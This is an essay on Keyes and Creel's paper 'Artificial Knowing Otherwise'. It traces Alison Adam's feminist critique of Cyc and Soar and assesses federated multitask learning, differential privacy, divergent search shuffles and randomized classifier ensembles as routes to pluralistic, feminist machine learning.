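# Keyes and Creel's "Artificial Knowing Otherwise" and the feminist epistemology of machine learning

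## The 2022 paper and the 1998 book it builds on

*Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (2022), by Os Keyes and Kathleen Creel, is a paper in feminist philosophy about machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program picks up statistical patterns from data. It appeared in *Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*. The title echoes *Artificial Knowing* (1998), a book in which Alison Adam examined the AI of the 1980s and 1990s and asked whose knowledge it contained. Keyes and Creel ask the same question about later systems and look for existing machine-learning techniques that could serve feminist ends.

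Keyes was then a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington and has since become a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Os Keyes*. Creel was an assistant professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University. Their paper grew out of a 2021 workshop on feminism, social justice and AI, which led to a special issue edited by the philosopher Carla Fehr. In her introduction to the issue, *Feminism, Social Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Fehr (2022) explains that participants answered a public call, discussed one another's full papers, then revised their own and submitted them to double-anonymous review. Most of the contributors write about harm, such as search suggestions that insult people or feeds that create distrust. Fehr places Keyes and Creel under a separate heading, "Looking Forward",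 and introduces them by asking what it would mean to create feminist AI.

### Who is S?

Textbook accounts of knowledge often start from the formula "S knows that p", where S is a person and p is a statement, such as "grass is green". Philosophers then argue about what S needs besides a true belief to know that p, and who S is doesn't matter to that argument.

Adam and Furnival (2010), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, an article first printed in 1995, object to leaving S unspecified. They follow Lorraine Code, who asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether the sex of the knower is epistemically significant. Code's paper is one of the earliest that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* lists for the field. They argue that every actual observer has a body, a history and a place in society. When philosophers describe S as though S had none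 of these, they tacitly give S somebody's position, which tends to be that of people whose authority nobody challenges. Anyone who sees the matter differently then looks biased or eccentric beside an S who supposedly has no position. Feminist critics call this a "view from nowhere", Thomas Nagel's phrase for a standpoint free of any particular perspective, and say that it usually hides a dominant group's view.

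Feminist epistemology is the study of how social position, gender and power shape who counts as a knower and what counts as knowledge. Its central concept is situated knowledge, meaning knowledge held from a particular social and bodily position. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, Elizabeth Anderson gives the examples of a thief who sees a lock as an obstacle while its owner sees it as security, and a patient who reads his symptoms as a heart attack while his doctor diagnoses heartburn. She adds that feminist epistemologists do not claim that "2+2=4" or "grass is green" is gendered knowledge. They study the many cases where the knower's identity does make a difference, and part of their work is determining which cases those are.

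Feminist epistemologists disagree about what should replace the blank S. Feminist empiricists would keep the ideal of neutral inquiry and apply it more strictly. Adam and Furnival think this does not go far enough, since it leaves men as the norm from which others deviate. They also doubt standpoint theory, which holds that oppressed people are better placed to see certain truths, because it still assumes a single truth. They lean towards a plurality of views but worry that plurality without political commitments ends in "anything goes". Keyes and Creel also lean towards plurality and share this worry, since somebody still has to decide which perspectives a system shows.

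### Cyc and Soar

Adam lectured in computation at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology and had worked as a systems analyst, so she knew how people build software. She criticized two large projects in symbolic AI, which reasons by applying explicit rules to statements or symbols written by people.

Symbolic AI had produced "expert systems", programs that held a specialist's facts and rules in a field such as medicine. They made strange mistakes at the edges of their fields. Provo (2022), in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*, repeats a story that MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, once brought up prior amniocentesis for a male patient because its rules did not include the fact that men do not get pregnant. Douglas Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 to supply the missing common sense. His staff read encyclopedia entries and newspaper articles, then typed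 in both the stated facts and what the writer had assumed readers already knew. Some of the results were obvious, such as that if I am in Manchester, then my left foot is in Manchester. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of owning a computer without Cyc on it.

Another entry held that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket when going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Adam replied that a driver's gender, age, race and type of car may all affect the odds. Her objection can be right even if the rule is true. In an invented example, if 90 of every 100 drivers run a 2 per cent risk of a ticket at that speed and the other 10 run a 20 per cent risk, the average is 3.8 per cent. "Unlikely" is then right for drivers in general but a poor guide for a driver in the smaller group, because the rule assumes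 an S whom the police mostly leave alone.

Cyc's engineers tagged minority opinions as "belief", which Adam thought made things worse. Adam and Furnival explain that anything without the tag counted as knowledge and belonged to a world the engineers named TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe. The name openly identifies the builders as S, but the tagging obscured this by treating their views as plain facts and other people's as mere beliefs. Because the speeding rule counted as knowledge, a user who disagreed with it had little means of contesting it.

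The engineers did let Cyc hold rival theories side by side when they judged the theories to be of similar intellectual standing, as in economics, which they regarded as inexact. They also let it keep superseded theories that are still taught, such as Newton's physics. But the engineers still decided which theories qualified. Provo reports an example from Adam in which capitalism and Marxism might each get their own model, while a feminist economics that counts women's unpaid work might not.

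Adam had to work from the builders' published descriptions and examples, and most other critics have had to do the same because Cyc later became a proprietary product. The most alarming entries in the 1995 article are hypothetical. Adam and Furnival ask what Cyc might one day assert about women or about people of different races, and they allow that designers could equally well use such a system to expose unfairness. They have a good case that Cyc's design would conceal a partial view, but they had no means of measuring how partial its contents were.

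Allen Newell's project Soar, short for State, Operator and Result, was partial for a different reason. The program represents a problem as a set of possible states and searches them for one that matches its goal. Its strategies came from studies of human problem-solvers that Newell had carried out with Herbert Simon. The subjects were young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, working alone on artificial tasks. Adam objected that the developers assumed the makeup of this group was irrelevant to a general theory of thinking.

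The feminist argument goes further than that complaint about sampling, which any psychologist could make. By Adam's account, which Keyes and Creel retell, Newell and Simon regarded goal-directed motivation, an individual approach and biological "normality" as preconditions of rational problem-solving. This excluded people who solve problems by talking to each other, for instance, before the research began, and a larger sample chosen on the same principle would still have excluded them. York University's *Expert Systems*, a student guide to the book, repeats Adam's example that Soar could manage a chess problem but would break if asked for the most efficient way to cook and also get the children from school.

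### Three questions for machine learning

Most AI no longer runs on stores of typed statements, but Keyes and Creel argue that the older problem remains. Machine learning extracts patterns from existing data without an engineer dictating them, yet developers still present the results as neutral when they reflect the views of socially dominant groups. Keyes and Creel also argue that feminist scholars have become skilled at critiquing such systems but seldom try to imagine or build others, and that they should do this alongside their criticism. Keyes and Creel ask three questions, starting each time with Cyc and Soar, and answer each with a proposal.

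- *Whose knowledge?* This concerns the people from whom a system learns. The proposal is multitask federated learning, in which people keep their data on their own devices and can set learning goals of their own.
- *Which knowledge?* This concerns the views that reach the user. The authors propose divergent search, which deliberately mixes results from different regions or viewpoints, and ensembles, sets of separately trained models whose differing answers the designer lets stand.
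- *What knowledge?* This concerns the ideal of the knower as a self-sufficient reasoner. The proposal is to keep a human in the loop, a person who labels, checks or decides at set points, and to aim for trust that matches how reliable the system is.

### From typed facts to learned patterns

All of this depends on whether a complaint about Cyc is still a complaint about a program that nobody dictated to.

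A model trained on the records of all drivers, given only their speed and rewarded only for low average error, will arrive at Lenat's rule about speeding tickets without anyone typing it in. The choice of data now determines much of what Cyc's staff once entered by hand. Keyes and Creel point to the large free collections on which developers rely, including Flickr's photographs, Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl, each with its own slant. People also still choose the problem and the measure of success, and users still see an answer with no visible author. Keyes and Creel cite Safiya Noble's finding that an image search for "business attire" returned only white men in suits.

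The two cases are less alike when it comes to identifying S. Adam could fairly say that Cyc contained its builders' beliefs, because the builders had written them down. The engineers behind an image search need not believe that only white men wear business attire, and some would be embarrassed by the result. Keyes and Creel nevertheless write of systems that represent the world as their developers "BelieveItToBe". That description fits the choice of data and goals much better than it fits what the model ends up containing. The difference matters in practice because a new team could have rewritten Cyc's sentences one at a time, whereas a new team at a search company would inherit the learned associations until it changed the data or the objective.

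Trained networks are also harder to inspect. A critic could read the speeding rule, see that it lacked a belief tag and dispute it. A network contains no such sentence, so critics have to infer its slant from many outputs. But unlike Cyc's method, machine learning can find patterns that no engineer thought of. If the records include the driver's age and race and the type of car, a model may learn that the risk varies between drivers. The model is still limited to what somebody recorded, rather than to what its builders found obvious.

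One part of Adam's critique is dated. She complained that symbolic AI dealt only in "knowing that" and left out "knowing how", the skill that people acquire by practice and with their bodies. Programs that recognise faces or finish sentences do things that nobody managed to write out as rules, so the charge that AI admits only explicit propositions does not apply to them. They may still not have know-how in her sense, since they have no bodies. Keyes and Creel do not take up this part of her critique.

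Provo applies the critiques of Cyc point by point to two other projects, Wikidata, the open database connected with Wikipedia, and Schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to describe the contents of their pages. These projects are closely related to Cyc. After leaving Cyc, Guha helped design the data format behind such projects and then created Schema.org. Provo's results are mixed. Both projects fully share Cyc's premise that knowledge fits into formal statements. Wikidata does not share Cyc's secrecy, since anyone can edit it, attach a reference to a claim and label an item in many languages. Its labels still match imperfectly across languages. The item labelled "ice cream" in English is labelled "gelato" in Italian, although gelato also has a separate item. Both projects also avoid Cyc's troubles with common sense at large because they have the narrower aim of describing things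 and finding information about them.

Her comparison does not extend to neural networks, so it cannot settle the matter for Keyes and Creel, but it does blur their contrast between past and present systems. Many AI platforms draw facts from Wikimedia's contents, so some of the systems that supposedly replaced hand-entered statements still rely on them. Keyes and Creel concede in a footnote that monolithic ontologies, single structured catalogues of everything, are still common.

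### Building as well as taking apart

Keyes and Creel take the term for the constructive half of their thesis, "critical technical practice," from Philip Agre, who had tried to reform AI from within. It means building technology while questioning the assumptions behind it, with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique. Their model is Adam, who closed her book with a chapter on feminist AI projects. Furnival had already written a prototype program that gave advice on sex discrimination law, but she and Adam lacked the money and time to test it with a wider public. Keyes and Creel describe designs but build none, so by Agre's standard they have only planned a critical technical practice.

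Their nearest predecessor is *Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. It warns against treating better representation in the data as a sufficient remedy, and it collects projects that let more people make and use data, such as collaborative maps of femicides. Keyes and Creel admire these projects but observe that none of them needs machine learning, which usually requires more data than a small group can gather. They add that mapping leaves "the algorithm" itself unquestioned. They name exceptions to their claim that feminists rarely build, including Turkopticon, which Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created on behalf of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

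Keyes's earlier work looks at first like an argument against the whole enterprise. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) studied automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person from a photograph or video. Keyes read 58 research papers published from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading venues. The researchers treated gender as binary in 94.8 per cent of the papers, as unchangeable in 72.4 per cent and as identifiable from the body in 60.3 per cent. That last figure was 82.1 per cent among papers mainly about gender. The counts include papers that relied on these ideas only implicitly, and they depend on one reader's judgement, though a second reader would be very unlikely to overturn the finding that most papers treated gender as binary. Keyes then examined 12 papers in human-computer interaction that used the software as a research tool. None mentioned transgender people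 or any limit to the software's model of gender.

On this account, the software takes the place of S. It assigns a gender to the person in the picture, who, Keyes argues, knows their own gender better. Adding trans people to the training data cannot fix this, because the system would still assign a gender without asking. Keyes's advice was to stop building the software, but in the same paper Keyes also called for replacements that respect what people say about themselves, such as social media studies that use the pronouns and terms users choose in their profiles.

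Keyes has been harsher elsewhere. In *Counting the Countless*, an essay in the magazine *Real Life*, they call data science a profound threat to queer people and reject reforms that respond to every exclusion by collecting more data. They write that the cure for intrusive tracking is not "track me better". In an interview that Mackereth published as *Os Keyes on Avoiding Universalism and 'Silver Bullets' in Tech Design*, Keyes mocks the industry's search for a single device that fixes a problem everywhere and for everyone. Fehr identifies the need to move beyond technological solutions as a theme of the special issue, but Keyes and Creel's paper is not among the five she lists as sharing it.

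The recommendation of federated learning and ensembles in "Artificial Knowing Otherwise" is mostly consistent with Keyes's earlier views. In the interview, Keyes criticizes universal designs, asks for technology that is small, local and answerable to a community, and finds it hard to regard work that only tears down as feminist scholarship. The essay ends by calling for a "radical data science" that would give people control of their own data and make room for plural ways of being, which comes close to describing the 2022 proposals. Keyes and Creel also say that multitask federated learning is no "fix" by itself and does not change how data arise or whom society believes. They do not defend gender recognition either. Their examples are search engines, language tools and decision aids, whose purpose does not require telling people who they are.

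One of the essay's objections also applies to small, local systems. Keyes points out that anyone counting free-text answers about gender must first decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" count as the same category, and that either choice loses something. A community that trains a classifier on its own data, on its own devices and for its own purposes still has to make that decision.

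## Learning from many people without pooling their data

A system may reflect a dominant group's views because that group supplied most of its data. Keyes and Creel think that collecting data from everyone else would leave too much unchanged, since the same companies would still choose the data, own the model and decide what to use it for.

Their example is facial recognition. In *Diversity in Faces* (2019), Merler, Ratha and colleagues presented IBM's annotations of one million publicly available photographs of faces from Flickr, made with ten schemes for measuring facial features. They asked whether existing training data "fairly represent the distribution of faces we see in the world". According to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019), IBM promoted the collection as a way to reduce bias but had no express consent from the photographers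 or the people in the pictures. IBM relied on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse an image without paying. Photographers who wanted a picture removed had to email IBM a link to it, although IBM had not revealed whose accounts it had used.

Keyes and Creel conclude that companies used a complaint about bias to justify putting more people under surveillance. Collecting data from more people may well reduce errors for those whom earlier datasets left out, but it doesn't help someone who would rather the software did not recognise her at all. The case doesn't prove that every attempt at inclusion leads to more surveillance. Keyes and Creel also urge caution because adding people by category can treat fluid identities as fixed, and because some communities have good reasons to withhold what they know.

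The same difficulty arises in a project of Adam's that was not intended as surveillance. She proposed a language program modelled on what she saw as women's ways of doing conversational repair, which is how speakers notice and fix misunderstandings. Existing accounts of conversation were based mostly on how white men talked. Adam acknowledged that her model described white, middle-class Anglo-American English and probably would not fit, for example, New York Jewish speech.

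To build her program by conventional machine learning, a developer would gather a vast number of women's conversations, standardise them, store them in one place and train one model on them. The women would hand over their speech to an organisation that decided what counted as repair and who could use the result. Keyes and Creel would hesitate to call such a system feminist. The problem Adam raised in her caveat would also get worse, because a single model would lean towards the women who supplied the most conversations.

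### Protecting people inside a large database

Engineers already have ways to protect people whose data is held in a central collection, but deleting names is not enough. Keyes and Creel cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, date of birth and sex together singled out 87 per cent of the United States population in 1997. Sweeney used such details to find the records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous health data.

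One defence, k-anonymity, requires at least k people in the data to share each combination of identifying features. If k is 3, someone who knows a patient's birthday and zip code will find at least three matching records and cannot tell which is hers. But if all the matching records list the same diagnosis, he still learns her diagnosis.

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. Keyes and Creel describe it as making minor changes to the data, such as altering the day in a date of birth. That gloss is loose, since altered birthdays guarantee nothing by themselves, though they go on to quote a sound definition from Cynthia Dwork. The standard definition concerns the randomised procedure that produces an answer from the data. As Microsoft's *Database Privacy* explains it, the probability of every possible output must stay almost the same when one individual joins or leaves the database.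 In symbols, if *D* and *D′* are two databases that differ by one person, *M* is the procedure and *S* is any set of outputs, then

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, an output with a 10 per cent chance of occurring without a given woman's record has at most about an 11 per cent chance with it. Harvard's *Differential Privacy* stresses that the guarantee covers any individual and any data set, so it protects people with unusual details too.

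Keyes and Creel raise an objection to both methods from the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015), he argues that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what. According to Keyes and Creel, he objects that formal privacy measures guard against an outsider who queries the database, when the greater danger may be the database itself. Thieves can steal all of it, employees can misuse it and state agencies can search it. The value of ε doesn't measure how many people a breach would expose or how few people control access.

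This is a fair criticism of a company that first collects everything and then adds noise to its answers. It is a weaker criticism when each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, because the company then never holds the accurate records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that this local version often makes the results much less useful. Neither version gives the people in the data any say over which questions the company asks.

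### From a travelling model to goals of one's own

Keyes and Creel therefore look for a way to leave the data where they are, and they reach it in three steps.

Keyes and Creel begin with what they call distributed learning. A model passes from phone to phone, learning a little from the model on each one without accessing the messages stored there. This removes the need for a central database, which resolves much of Rogaway's worry. But whoever designed the model and sent it out still chose its goal, so Keyes and Creel call the arrangement hierarchical.

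Keyes and Creel next discuss federated learning, in which data holders keep their data and send out only model updates to be combined. They say that this makes users less dependent on the central model and gives its developers less control. They concede that someone at the centre often still chooses the problem.

The last step is multitask federated learning. Multitask learning trains a model on several goals at once, usually with part of the model shared between them. Keyes and Creel describe a federated form in which people can decide what learning to allow and contribute to goals "of their own or others' devising". A group of speakers could then train a model on the kind of repair that mattered to them, without giving anyone their conversations.

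Keyes and Creel rely heavily on the survey by Avent and colleagues, but their terms differ from the survey's. The survey defines federated learning as having a central server. It puts learning that passes directly between devices in a separate category, "fully decentralized" learning, which has no central coordinator. So the move from the travelling model to federated learning, which Keyes and Creel present as progress, reintroduces a coordinator. They are right, though, that removing the server does not remove the hierarchy. Avent and colleagues point out that a central authority may still choose the model and the algorithm. They add that the participant who proposes a task could make these decisions, or that all the participants could make them by consensus, which is close to what Keyes and Creel want.

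The sources give less support to the idea that participants set the goals. When Keyes and Creel introduce multitask federated learning, they cite a 1997 article by Rich Caruana that covers only multitask learning and predates the term "federated learning" by almost two decades. They also cite the survey, but there a "task" is the problem of fitting a model to one participant's data. Two phones that both predict the next word can have different tasks in this sense because their owners write differently, even if neither owner has chosen a goal.

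Ordinary practice is even further from their description. In the workflow that Avent and colleagues set out, a model engineer identifies the problem before any device takes part. The phones then train while they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and the engineers intend the owners not to notice. This timing spares the battery, but the owners are far from deciding what learning to allow.

### What averaging does to a minority

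McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its best-known method, federated averaging. In each round the server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current model. Each one trains it on local data and returns the result. The server then averages what comes back:

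$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the set of model parameters that participant *k* returns, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant holds, and *n* is the total number of records. A participant with more records therefore has more influence.

Suppose that three groups hold 800, 150 and 50 records, so that their weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The model has one parameter. Its best value is 0 for the largest group and 1 for each of the others, and every group trains until it reaches its own best value. The average is

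$$0.80\times 0+0.15\times 1+0.05\times 1=0.20.$$

The shared model ends up close to the majority's. If error is measured as the squared distance from each group's best value, it is 0.04 for the largest group and 0.64 for each of the smaller ones. Pooling all 1,000 records and minimising the total error would also give a shared value of 0.20. Federated averaging keeps the data separate but still gives the largest group the most influence. Weighting the groups equally would give 0.67, which favours the two smaller groups, so somebody has to choose whether to weight by records or by groups.

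The weights also depend on who takes part. McMahan and colleagues mention that speakers of American and British English will probably charge their phones at different times. A system that trains only on charging phones could therefore train more on one group's data than the other's at a given hour, without anyone deciding this.

### A separate model for each participant

Multitask learning can avoid the compromise at 0.20. Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, train a separate model for each participant while letting the models learn from one another. Their method, MOCHA, solves problems of the form

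$$\min_{W,\Omega}\;\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\ell_t\!\left(w_t^{\top}x_t^{i},\,y_t^{i}\right)+\mathcal{R}(W,\Omega).$$

The first part sums the errors that each participant's model $w_t$ makes on that participant's own examples. The second part, $\mathcal{R}$, pulls related models closer together, and the matrix Ω specifies which models are related.

In the example with three groups, removing the second part gives each group its own best value of 0, 1 and 1. But the smallest group's 50 records may be too few for a reliable estimate, so it gains if the method links it to the group with 150 records, which has the same best value. If the method pulls all three models together strongly enough, they all return to 0.20. The benefit to a minority therefore depends on which groups the method treats as similar. In MOCHA, the central server updates Ω, which requires only the models, not the data.

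Smith and colleagues compared their approach with one global model and with separate local models that shared nothing. They used movement data from 30 people's phones, sensor data from 38 people wearing Google Glass and readings from 23 roadside sensors. They trained on 75 per cent of each data set, tested on the rest and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Average error, per cent | One global model | Separate local models | Multitask models |
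|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting or another activity (phones) | 2.23 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| Eating or another activity (Google Glass) | 5.34 | 4.92 | 2.02 |
| Type of passing vehicle (roadside sensors) | 13.4 | 7.81 | 6.59 |

These results support one part of Keyes and Creel's case. People differ enough, even in how they sit and eat, that a single model for everyone performed worst, and each person's model improved when it also drew on the other people's models. But the researchers chose what the phone users' models would predict, and they chose the same thing for all 30 users, whether the person was sitting.

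The error function $\ell_t$ is indexed by participant, so participants could in principle measure success differently or label their examples for different purposes, though the experiment did not test this. They would still need to describe their data with the same set of features, and sharing would help only if their goals had something in common.

Most multitask methods rely on every participant taking part in each round and keeping its own model between rounds. Avent and colleagues consider them better suited to a few organisations than to millions of phones. Smith and colleagues found that their method could tolerate participants who dropped out occasionally, but it did not reach the correct solution if a participant never reported. It also did not work for deep neural networks. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, lists later methods that remove some of these limits.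 One of them, Ditto, gives each participant a personal model but adds a term that keeps it close to the global one, which can limit how much it helps a group that the global model serves badly.

### Federated learning of group opinion

Researchers have since applied federated learning to the preferences of different groups. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a model to predict how a group would answer survey questions. Developers could use such a predictor to adjust a large language model, a program that generates text, to different groups' preferences. The data came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. Srewa and colleagues trained the predictor on 60 per cent of the groups, treating each group as one participant in federated averaging, and tested it on the other 40 per cent.

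The federated predictor matched the unseen groups' answers about 4 per cent better than a centrally trained one. It neared its final performance at round 634, whereas the central version needed 1,180 epochs, or passes through the training groups. Srewa and colleagues describe this as 46 per cent faster. That holds for rounds of communication but does not show a saving in computation, because each federated round contained six local epochs. By round 634 a group had completed 3,804 epochs, more than three times as many as in central training.

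The predictor also avoids some of the problems with averaging. It receives a few of a group's earlier answers before it makes a prediction for that group, so one shared set of parameters can produce different predictions for different groups. Larger data sets still had more weight in training. The experiment was a simulation with survey data that Pew had already collected, and none of the respondents chose a goal or controlled a device.

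*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025), by the same team, examines what happens when groups disagree. The team treated each country in the Pew data as a participant. A language model on the server answered survey questions, each country's predictor scored the answers, and the server combined the scores into one reward used to train the model further. The team compared taking the lowest score, the highest score, the average, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose preferences the model has matched poorly so far.

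Whoever picks the rule for combining groups' scores can determine which answer wins, even if the groups' data stay private. Suppose three groups score answer A at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, answer B at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, and answer C at 0.4 each. The highest-score rule selects A, which only one group likes. The average selects B, which the first two groups like but the third does not. The lowest-score rule selects C, which no group strongly likes or dislikes.

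The differences in the experiment were often small. Srewa and colleagues recommend their adaptive rule as the best protection for the worst-served group, but their figures are mixed. When they trained the model to rank answers and rewarded it by a points system called the Borda count, the adaptive rule had the highest average score on that measure, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging, at 0.47 against 0.45. They acknowledge that the Pew questions may make agreement between groups relatively easy. All four rules also produce a single reward for a single model, so they settle disagreement but fall short of pluralism in Keyes and Creel's sense, which would keep the several views visible.

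### Who runs the server

Someone has to run the server in each of these federated systems. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, drew on discussions with 15 experts from health, finance and energy. They conclude that whoever controls the server has considerable power, because they decide how to combine the updates and when to ask for them, and may also have a say in who owns the finished model. They distinguish in-house systems, such as Google's, from consortia, such as a tumour-detection project involving 71 sites on six continents. They also expect participants with more data to use that advantage in negotiations, so a large group could gain influence over the rules as well as the average.

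A consortium comes closer to what Keyes and Creel have in mind, since its members can at least bargain over the rules. However, Keyes and Creel's third step depends on defining the problem, which Barbereau and colleagues recognize as part of governance but leave out of their framework.

Recent attempts to open up the training of language models also rely on a central server. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, want universities and smaller firms to be able to train models that only a few large companies can now afford. In their design, a cloud server holds the authoritative copy of the model, partly because institutional firewalls make direct connections between sites unrealistic. Each institution can adapt the model to its own data and objectives, which gives organisations some of the freedom that Keyes and Creel want for individuals. *Federated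 Learning is a Lens towards a Democratized Future* (2026), a position paper, treats federated learning more as a model for a cooperative and accountable industry than as a finished method for creating one.

The server's operator may also learn more than participants expect. Keyes and Creel describe what leaves the device as anonymised and already minimised, but the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) warns against assuming that model updates are anonymous, because an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from them or work out whether a particular record was in the training data. McMahan and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that if a model has a separate parameter for each word, the parameters that change reveal exactly which words the user typed.

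Keyes and Creel mention a remedy, secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many updates. Differential privacy can be added, but it may disadvantage the people they most want to include. Avent and colleagues note that with such protections a purely local model can become the better choice, particularly for atypical participants. Even so, a thief who breaks into the server won't find everyone's messages, which is an improvement on the central database that Rogaway feared.

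The main objection to Keyes and Creel is that the server's operator still sets the goal. They accept much of this in advance, since they offer multitask federated learning only as a partial solution. That defends their claims about where data stay and, with the warning about leaks, about privacy. It is a weaker defence of the claim that people can pursue their own goals, because this ability was supposed to distinguish the third step from ordinary federated learning, and participants would need the operator's agreement to have it.

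Keeping their own data gives groups something to bargain with. A photographer in IBM's collection could only ask for a picture to be removed, whereas a group that holds its own recordings can refuse the next round of training. The model may still retain what it has already learned from them. For Adam's language project, several groups of women could set up a consortium, run the server themselves and vote on what to train. They would still have to agree on what counts as repair, and on whether the group with the most recordings should have the most say.

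## Showing several perspectives instead of one ranking

Even if several groups trained their own models, users of a search engine that blended the results into one ranking could not tell that the groups disagreed. Keyes and Creel discuss this problem under the question "which knowledge?". Cyc could not represent how one event looks to different observers, and Keyes and Creel find much the same limit in current systems, whether they give everyone the same answer or tailor it to each user.

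### One answer for everyone, or each user's own

In Keyes and Creel's terms, a system universalises when it picks out what most people do or want and presents it to everybody. Most people who type "Feminist Philosophy Quarterly" into a search engine want the journal's website. Others want one of its articles, its instructions for authors, a critique of it or the website of another journal, *Hypatia*, but the engine ranks the results for all of them by the same criteria of relevance. This does little harm, since they can scroll down. Noble reports more serious cases, including an image search for "business attire" that showed white men in suits and searches for "Black girls" that returned only erotica. A Black girl who wanted to read about girls like herself got results that suited a very different searcher.

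A personalised system learns about each user and fits the results to her. It might show her business attire that suits her, or that suits the sort of person the platform takes her for. Keyes and Creel object that she never finds out what anyone else sees. Personalisation is more often criticised for shutting people in echo chambers and polarising them, but they concede that empirical studies attribute polarisation to other causes. They connect their own objection with "world-travelling", the philosopher María Lugones's term for entering into another person's experience of the world, including how one appears to that person. A personalised ranking shows users only their own view, whereas a universal ranking at least confronts them with another, though it is an idealised version of a dominant group's view.

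Tailoring by country has a similar effect. *Search Atlas* (Ochigame and Ye, 2021) presented a tool for comparing search results across borders. Gizmodo reported Ye's example of a Google search for "Crimean annexation". In Russia, the results focused on the consequences for the Russian Federation; in Ukraine, on "occupation"; and in the Netherlands, on European Union sanctions. Such differences can come from local laws or from Google's attempts to match local interests, without anyone intending to hide anything. But a user in Kyiv or Amsterdam sees only the local results, with no sign that they differ elsewhere.

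### From a display rule to separate models

Rodrigo Ochigame's "divergent shuffle" reorders search results so that the first ten come from at least four regions of the world. Keyes and Creel use the example of a search for scientific papers on "climate change". They label each paper by its region and its rank within that region. The five regions are North America and Western Europe (treated as one), Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and Asia.

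| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | NA1 | NA2 | NA3 | NA4 | NA5 | LA1 | NA6 | NA7 | NA8 | NA9 |
| Shuffled | LA1 | EE1 | AF1 | AS1 | NA1 | AS2 | EE2 | AF2 | NA2 | LA2 |

The original list has nine papers from North America and Western Europe, and the shuffled list has two from each region. Shuffling requires only a rule about what to display, with no new training. But the engine still scores every paper by the criteria that produced the original list. If those criteria favor heavily cited papers, the two Latin American papers shown may be the ones that North American researchers already cite.

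With multitask learning, designers could go further and train one model on several criteria of relevance, each suited to different people, then shuffle the resulting lists together. One criterion might favour papers that climate modellers use and another those that help farmers plan for drought, so the order within a region could change too. The criteria would still share the labels in the data and the model's internal representation of the papers, so any distinction lost in that representation would be lost for both groups.

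Keyes and Creel's most thorough option is to keep separate models that rely on different data, categories or learning methods. One community's model could then classify a paper about drought under migration while another's classified it under agriculture. Engineers can merge such models, including those from federated training, into a global one, but Keyes and Creel point out that merging isn't always necessary.

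### Drawing one model at random

Engineers usually combine the answers of the models in an ensemble because the models' mistakes partly cancel out. Keyes and Creel suggest not combining the answers, an idea they take from *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017). Courts often assign cases to judges at random, and judges differ. When a government replaces many officials with one algorithm, that variety disappears. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues propose to restore it by training several classifiers and drawing one at random for each case.

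The draw has a cost in accuracy. Suppose three models each decide correctly 80 per cent of the time and err independently. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896.$$

The vote is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a member drawn at random, which is the members' average accuracy.

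The two methods also treat individuals differently. An applicant whom only one of the three models would accept always loses the vote but has a one-in-three chance of winning the draw. An applicant whom two models would accept always wins the vote but has a one-in-three chance of losing the draw. If the models disagree because one incorrectly predicts who will repay a loan, the draw only adds mistakes. The draw is easier to justify if the models reflect different reasonable ideas of a good employee, because a vote would then apply the most common idea every time.

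Grgić-Hlača and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two classifiers that each accept half the men and half the women. Both accept the same men, but they accept opposite halves of the women. If a fair draw decides which classifier to use, every woman has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance. Half the men are still always accepted and the other half always rejected, because random choice spreads opportunity only where the classifiers disagree. The paper also points out that a single classifier can give opposite results to two nearly identical people on either side of its cut-off, and that a draw among different cut-offs reduces this difference.

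Their examples are small and invented, and the most extreme is hard to accept. It treats the sexes equally by tossing a coin between a classifier that admits only women and one that admits only men. A woman sent to the men-only classifier could still complain that it rejected her for her sex.

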